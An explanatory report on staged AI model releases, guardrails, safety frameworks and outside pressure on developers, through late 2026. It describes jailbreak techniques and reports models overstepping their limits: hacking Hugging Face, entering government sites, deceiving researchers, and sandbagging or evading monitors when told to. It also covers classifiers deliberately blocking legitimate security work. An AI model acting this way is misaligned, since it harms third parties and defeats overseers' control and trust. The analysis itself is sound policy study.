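# Staged AI model releases, added guardrails, and who can impose conditions on developers

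## What a staged release is and who can set conditions on it

In a staged release, a developer first gives an AI model to a few users, or releases it in a limited form, and widens access later. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers stage a release when they think a model could do serious harm if misused, or when they do not yet know whether it could. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to criminals who want to break in as it is to engineers who repair the flaws.

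For several years developers largely decided for themselves how to release their models. In 2026 the US government ordered one company to restrict its newest models and asked another to limit a launch, and customers and business partners began setting their own terms. Readers of an announcement often can't tell whether a rival, a law or the developer's own policy determined how a model was released.

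*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a paper on how developers publish models, describes a staged release as one spread over a predetermined period, with time between stages to monitor for abuse and study possible harms. It gives no standard length, but estimates that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A later forum post, *Staged release*, points out that the term lost its precise meaning once companies mostly sold access to their models instead of publishing them. It can now mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a small number of users, or releasing the full model with some features switched off.

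The post's author was only half convinced that stages matter. They add little if a new model is barely better than what is already available, or if its developer has excellent testing and monitoring. But the author doubted that any company's testing and monitoring were that good yet, and expected stages to matter more once modest gains in ability could enable catastrophic misuse.

The early stages of a release do not always involve a weaker model. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google released the model in autumn 2026 first to trusted cyber defenders, without the cyber guardrails. Developers, businesses and consumers were to get it later. In this kind of arrangement, called trusted access, vetted organisations get a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use.

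### Guardrails and safety frameworks

A guardrail, which many sources call a "safeguard", is a technical or access measure that stops people from using a model for specified harms. Developers build some guardrails into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as a safety classifier, a separate and usually much smaller AI system that checks the user's requests and the model's answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers increasingly combine guardrails so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another.

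A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's guardrails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, gives examples: a user can write the request in Morse code, translate it into a language that is scarce in the training data, or break a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Leading models now resist most known jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones, and one crowdsourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train a model against it, so their defenses lag behind new attacks. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, allows a whole class of harmful uses, while an ordinary one might produce a single bad answer.

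No developer can therefore promise that nobody will break its guardrails. A condition such as "release it once it is safe" soon leads to an argument about how much failure is tolerable and who decides.

Many developers set conditions on themselves through a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which guardrails before training or release continues. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A typical framework names a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and commits the company to test for it and to add protections if a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the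 "Critical" level needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Nine of the twelve frameworks set out when the company would halt a deployment, and eight set out when it would halt development. All twelve provide for later revision, so a company can change a rule it no longer wants to follow. California's Senate Bill 53 limits that freedom somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but developers still set their own thresholds.

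### Hosted models and published weights

Everything a model has learned is contained in its weights, the numbers that training produces. A company can offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on its own computers or a cloud provider's and letting people send requests through an app or a programming interface. It can instead publish the weights as a file that anyone may download and run.

With a hosted model, every request passes through machines the developer controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, notes that this lets the developer monitor use, limit its volume, cut off an abusive customer, improve a guardrail quickly or shut the model down. The developer can't do any of this to a copy someone else has downloaded. That person can retrain the model, strip out its guardrails, build it into other software and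 pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

No one can recall the copies of a model once it has been published. Websites that distribute models can delete the file, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a determined person can still get a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Publication also has benefits. It lets people with little money study and adapt models that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and keep sensitive data on their own machines.

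Hosting a model limits access to it only while its weights stay secure. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

The difference also determines when an outsider can usefully intervene. A government that objects to a hosted model can have it withdrawn after launch, but its only good opportunity to stop the publication of weights is before the developer releases them.

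### GPT-2, 2019

In the first well-known staged release, OpenAI published the model's weights, so it could not undo any of the stages. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for not publishing the full model. In its report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

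In February, OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The later report describes the release as staged from the beginning. According to MIT Technology Review, however, OpenAI originally held the model back, then revised that stance in May and began to speak of a "staged release".

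OpenAI used the nine months for research, much of it with universities. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Cornell also had people rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, while the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use.

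In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That does not settle whether the caution was worthwhile. The public had only had the smaller versions until then, so the finding is little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

No law required OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-2, and no customer had asked it to, but what its competitors published limited how much it could achieve by waiting. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and before the November release others had published larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of the whole process. A few organisations, including Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University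 of Washington, followed its example and held back large models of their own.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics in the field, who claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. François Chollet, who founded the Keras software library, also called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. There was a scientific complaint too, that outsiders could not check results from a model they did not have. People in AI policy were mostly favourable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They liked the attempt to work out norms for publishing risky research, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

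The accusation is difficult to test, because any warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model. OpenAI eventually published everything, along with findings suggesting that the full model was a smaller advance than the February announcement had implied. This is some evidence against the accusation, but it doesn't rule it out.

### Who can set conditions, and at what cost

Outside parties can hold a developer to a condition when they have leverage, meaning they can impose serious consequences if the developer refuses. Leverage takes different forms.

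| Outside party | What it can do | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Order a restriction, for instance by requiring an export licence | Lost sales from the day of the order, and penalties for disobeying |
| Regulator | Investigate, demand documents, enforce a statute | Fines, legal bills, forced changes to the product |
| Customer | Refuse to buy, or write terms into the contract | Lost revenue, which may go to a rival |
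| Cloud partner | Decline to host or resell the model | Less computing power and fewer routes to buyers |
| Investor | Withhold money or sell shares | More expensive capital, pressure on management |

A party that could impose these penalties may choose not to. For example, when Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was putting off training its next model, its shares, which it had listed on 19 November, rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading proves little, but it shows that investors do not automatically punish a delay.

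The same restriction on a model can also have different origins. A developer may decide on it alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the November delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. A developer may also agree to a request it could lawfully refuse, as OpenAI did in June 2026 when it limited GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request. Or it may face a legal order, like the directive that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline the same month.

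News coverage can easily confuse requests with orders. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) covers both companies in one headline, although one was responding to a request and the other to an order. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened legally if the developer had refused.

The test has limits, because a request can be harder to refuse when another company has just received an order. OpenAI announced its restriction two weeks after the Commerce Department had in effect banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, and said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI could have refused without breaking a law, but it had just seen what the government was prepared to do to a competitor. Under a law like California's, a framework that a company wrote voluntarily can also become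 binding.

### Main episodes, 2019 to December 2026

- February to November 2019: OpenAI publishes GPT-2 in four sizes.
- 2022: The weights of Stable Diffusion leak 12 days after its hosted release.
- September 2023: The first safety framework appears.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding software flaws.
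- June 2026: President Trump signs an executive order under which developers may volunteer new models for up to 30 days of government vetting before release.
- June 2026: Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US directive; Fable 5 is unavailable for almost three weeks.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers, and the government lets a small group use Mythos 5 again.
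- 30 September 2026: Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, as reported in AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and, as quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

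## Releases that developers staged or delayed by their own decision

Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held back a model, or stopped part of the work on one, without a legal order. Most of the delays that have ended lasted weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2's staged release, and most involved models that can break into computer systems. In 2019 OpenAI only had to decide when to publish a finished model, but by August 2026 it was stopping training runs on its own computers because its models had begun to do damage during testing.

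In the summer of 2025, in the earliest of these cases, OpenAI planned to publish a language model's weights for the first time since GPT-2, and the case resembles that earlier one. OpenAI postponed the release early in the summer and again in July, a week before the new date. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Altman cited no test result and did not know how long the work would take. According to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), the argument for waiting was that a company cannot take weights back after releasing them.

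OpenAI published the model on 5 August 2025 under the name gpt-oss, 24 days after Altman's post. Before the release, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, because anyone who downloaded the weights could try the same. It judged that even this copy stayed below the "High" level in its safety framework.

### Mythos Preview and trusted access

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 launch partners, and then to about 40 more organisations, to find and fix flaws in important software. MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple was one of the partners, and attributed the restriction to the model's ability to find serious flaws and potentially exploit them.

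The case for this kind of trusted access depends on giving defenders a head start. Attackers can do little with a flaw once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so defenders gain if they can search with the best model before attackers have one as good. How much they gain depends on how soon another developer releases a similar model. In this case it took about five months, until OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI rated Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A partner that needed half a year to repair its software would have got only part of the benefit. The fifty or so organisations with access were also a small share of those that write or run important software, and the rest had to wait for others to make fixes.

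In June, about two months after Glasswing began, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safety classifiers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described it as a safer version. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. In August, Mythos itself was still available only to selected companies.

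OpenAI has tried to restrict dangerous uses of a model without restricting the whole model. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by the time of Astra its guardrails varied by customer. Ordinary accounts get the default version. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, while vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue can use more of its hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company planned to offer Astra for advanced security work to a small group of testers first, then expand access through Daybreak Blue.

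This lets most people use the model for everything else, but it requires the company to judge both who is asking and why, because an engineer checking their own company's server and a criminal probing it may type the same request. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That is a real drawback when attackers are also using AI.

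Google's handling of Gemini 4 Argon falls between these two. Like Mythos Preview, the model went to trusted defenders first. Their version has no cyber guardrails, and Google planned from the beginning to release a public version after it. Anthropic instead began selling a separately named product two months after it started sharing Mythos.

### How a capability threshold becomes a delay

OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of a test result, and it has explained the delay in more detail than any developer has explained a comparable one. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal testing, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

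OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defines the Critical level with a description rather than a score. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal.

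The framework requires guardrails suited to each level, and any work that lacks them must stop until the company has built them. Reaching a threshold therefore delays a model only if the right guardrails don't exist yet, and only for as long as they take to build. OpenAI did not have them for Astra, having rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Because the Critical level also covers development, OpenAI now had to secure its own training and testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, reduced the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, which means carrying out tasks on a computer by itself.

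OpenAI also acted before it had finished measuring. Being unable to rule out a danger is a much easier standard to meet than having shown one, so a company that uses it will sometimes delay a harmless model. In this case, later evidence supported the early warning. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control in far more of these cases than GPT-5.6 Sol, using much less text. During the test, it also discovered and used two zero-days, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

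In a test that was not part of a benchmark, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a complete attack on the browser, which ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an account with no special rights to full control. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

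The rating still required some judgement. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert work that OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system, so someone else could have rated the model High on the same results. OpenAI chose the rating that obliged it to do more, which counts in its favour. But on the same day it also judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which allowed it to release the model. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when its own measures were sufficient.

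OpenAI had written its rule in 2023, and no official told it to apply the rule to Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers its legal obligations, describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which can go further than current law. But the delay may not count as fully voluntary, because under California's law on safety frameworks, OpenAI would have taken some legal risk by ignoring a rule it had published.

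### What OpenAI changed before it released Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. It had never given a release date, so the actual delay may have been shorter. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI limited the first phase to businesses so they could deal with their own vulnerabilities.

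The work in those weeks addressed the risks that a criminal could use Astra to do harm and that Astra could break into a system by itself while trying to finish a task. Other OpenAI models had done the latter in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI later estimated from retrospective tests that the guardrails on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which would mean that its customers were using the models under tighter control than its own researchers were.

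To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to be harder to jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts involving hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the roughly one in twelve that Astra didn't refuse, OpenAI relies on safety classifiers and on finding abusers afterwards.

To find out whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to it and added honeypots, fake targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual guardrails, attacked these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block. Astra's result was less perfect, but probably more realistic, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, where it received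 about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools, and stops the model if something looks unauthorised. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes get past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI pointed out that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring in most of these cases, and that Astra broke rules less often overall. Both points are fair,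 but the monitors are meant to catch what training fails to prevent, and they had become less reliable just as OpenAI was depending on them more. The framework allowed OpenAI to release the model without solving this, as long as the company judged the remaining risk acceptable.

### Training pauses and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

The Hugging Face break-in had already led OpenAI to slow down for reasons beyond Astra's threshold. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time. The company restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

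During the pause, OpenAI separated its research computers more strictly from the internet and from each other, and extended its monitoring. It had previously concentrated on monitoring the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

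Despite these measures, OpenAI paused a second time in September, when it stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, published by Japan Today. OpenAI later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

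While that pause was still on, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, announced that it "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

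The Associated Press called this a delay and the Journal called it a cancellation. Later events fit the Journal's description better. GPT-6.1 Astra does not appear to have come out, and OpenAI moved on to a 6.2 series. MacRumors reported that by 23 November OpenAI was bringing GPT-6.2 Sol to the chat service's paying users.

OpenAI made this decision because of how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. The threshold that delayed Astra doesn't explain it, since OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level and could have released another with the same guardrails. Jain cited a "bar" for the model's behavior but didn't publish a number. OpenAI had faced the same trade-off in July, when it paused its employees' access to a model trained for long tasks because the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, and OpenAI's usual pre-release tests had missed some of the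 new failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes that episode, after which the company built new tests based on what had gone wrong. A company can tighten a standard like this quickly when it learns something new, but outsiders have no fixed rule against which to check the decision.

### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

News reports disagreed about what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases. Johnson described a single six-week delay to the release of the latest model.

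Passages that reporters quoted from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) show that Anthropic had delayed both, separately and for different reasons. The six weeks apply to training. For its next model, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. The purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. Amodei added that the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

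Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. The pause delayed some launches and has no set end date; it will end when the classifiers improve. Amodei also mentioned that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. None of this affects the Claude models already on sale.

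The open-ended pause on releases may well cost Anthropic more than the six-week training delay that most of the reports mentioned. The pause holds back finished or nearly finished products that could be earning money now, while the model whose training was postponed does not exist yet, and customers would have waited months for it anyway.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. It let METR and other outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and it agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help train the next one. Amodei suggested that a law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before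 a significantly more powerful model could be used that way.

The table gives the outcome of each case as of early December 2026.

| What the developer held back | Reason | Who had access meanwhile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More tests before an irreversible step | Not the public | Published after 24 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Can find and exploit software flaws | About 50 organisations | Public got a more guarded version after about two months |
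| Some OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Does not apply | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical threshold not ruled out | OpenAI staff, under tighter controls | Released after 27 days with new guardrails |
| OpenAI's most advanced training, 20 September 2026 | Agents exceeded their instructions | Does not apply | Resumed after 11 days |
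| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Not the public | Abandoned |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Can find and exploit software flaws | Trusted cyber defenders | Wider release promised |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security and alignment | Does not apply | Training due to start in January |
| Anthropic's new releases, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers too weak | Not the general public | Continuing |

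### What rivals were doing at the time

OpenAI slowed down in August even though its rival Anthropic did not, which suggests that competition alone does not decide these matters. Days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the pause might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview four months earlier, but restricting access to a model does not require slowing its development.

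In November the positions were reversed. Anthropic paused general releases in the same month that OpenAI was rolling out its 6.2 models.

The companies' motives in September are harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped training on September 20 and gave up GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, and Google restricted Argon on September 30. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in an essay that month, and Altman had joined the call. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump in Washington on September 29, while their companies faced new pressure to answer for misuse of their models. A company that held back a model that week lost less ground than usual to its competitors and could cite its restraint to the president. OpenAI's test results may have been reason enough, but given the timing, the other motives can't be ruled out.

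Competition may have affected how long the delays lasted more than whether they happened. OpenAI kept smaller training runs going in August and put Astra on sale within four weeks. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, arguing that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. Delays can also be short because the work is limited. Isolating a set of computers or retraining a classifier has a definite end, whereas in 2019 OpenAI was waiting to see how society would react to GPT-2.

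### Is scarcity a form of marketing?

Sceptics argued that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release because this was good publicity, and the same suspicion fits many of the newer cases. Companies with shares to sell have a reason to make their products sound powerful. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called on leading laboratories to slow down or pause on 4 June, days after it reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation close to $1 trillion. When OpenAI released Astra, it announced both that the model was its first to cross the Critical threshold and that it surpassed Anthropic's best models and came meaningfully close to "artificial general intelligence", as Semafor reported. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its November delay.

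The objection can mean that the danger is invented, or that it is real and the company profits from talking about it. There is good evidence that it is not invented. Hugging Face was a real victim, and OpenAI's own models broke into it. Admitting this brought OpenAI no obvious prestige. V8's maintainers can check the claim that Astra found two zero-days in the software. GPT-6.1 Astra is a poor advertisement because OpenAI lost a product it had planned to launch within weeks and had to explain that the model misbehaved. A company that only wanted to make the model seem scarce would have let a few favoured customers use it.

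The claim that developers profit from real danger is much harder to refute, and Amodei only partly tries. He replies to critics with a theory called the "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, benefits from it, and so pushes its competitors to do the same. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and Amodei writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. On this view, voluntary restraint spreads because it earns a company a good reputation, so a delay that benefits Anthropic is not necessarily insincere.

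Amodei also says that restraint has at many points lost Anthropic revenue or much of its lead. OpenAI similarly wrote in August that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays". Neither company quantified these costs, apart from OpenAI's estimate of the computing that monitoring uses. The costs are believable, because stopping training runs and reassigning engineers is expensive, but outsiders have only the companies' word for how large they were.

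Another sceptical reading is that developers lack the computing power to serve everyone and present the shortage as caution. This doesn't fit Astra's guardrails well. A company short of computing power would limit each customer's use or raise the price, whereas OpenAI restricted one kind of work and added monitoring that used more computing power. With Mythos Preview, the two explanations are hard to separate, because serving about 50 organisations takes less computing power than serving the whole public, whatever the reason for choosing them. Anthropic's postponed training is also ambiguous, since it could free computers to serve paying customers for six weeks. But Anthropic was also taking people from its inference team, which works on running finished models, and a company mainly short of capacity would probably have kept them there.

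## The guardrails added to Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer a model of that strength to everyone once its guardrails could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June, Anthropic announced that its guardrails were now strong enough and launched a new model under two names. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with a new set of guardrails, and released Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity guardrails, only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published at launch, describes the two as configurations of a single model with the same weights.

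This arrangement lets Anthropic train a model once and then vary what each group can do with it. For example, it planned a third combination for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry guardrails off and the cyber guardrails on. The drawback is that the public product, unlike a weaker model, contains every ability of the restricted one, so someone who got past all of Fable 5's guardrails would have Mythos 5.

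Both versions cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also staged the launch because of limited computing capacity, a reason unrelated to safety. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, and the company then planned to charge them separately until it had enough capacity.

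### What happens to a request

Safety classifiers check both users' requests to Fable 5 and the model's output. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Another classifier covers work on building frontier language models. Anthropic at first applied this restriction without telling users, but changed it within two days.

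If no classifier triggers, Fable 5 answers, and the user gets effectively the same performance as from Mythos 5. If one does, the system sends the request to a fallback model, which answers instead, and the user sees a message about the switch. At launch, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic has also trained Fable 5 itself to decline some dangerous requests, and the company looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

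Because of the fallback, a mistaken block is a much smaller problem than a refusal would be. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored only four points above the next-best model, Opus 4.8, on a general index of ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Someone with an ordinary question may hardly notice the difference.

How much protection the guardrails give also depends on the fallback. The system card reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers hand those tasks to Opus 4.8. The public product therefore still has hacking ability, which the guardrails are meant to hold at the level of a model that Anthropic already sold.

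Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, but that average includes many people who never ask about security or biology. Some evaluators and security specialists often got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and on one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media reported that another security specialist, Matt Suiche, triggered the guardrails just by asking the model to "write secure code".

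### The categories of cyber use and the safety margin

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. It divides requests into four categories, two of which are "dual use", meaning the same work can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
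| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
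| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders do regularly, which Anthropic put there because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. High-risk dual use poses the same problem OpenAI faced with Astra, because a classifier often can't tell from the conversation whether the person asking has permission. A better classifier alone would not solve that, so Anthropic also needs trusted access.

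The rule on finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do. If many of them could find a flaw, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find and fix it too, but it wanted to block searches for the complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. The range of permitted searches should therefore grow whenever a rival releases a better model. Fable 5.1, released in early September, went further by letting users look for flaws in software, though it still passes requests to write exploits, or to search compiled programs for flaws, to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cyber guardrails were expected to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

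Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

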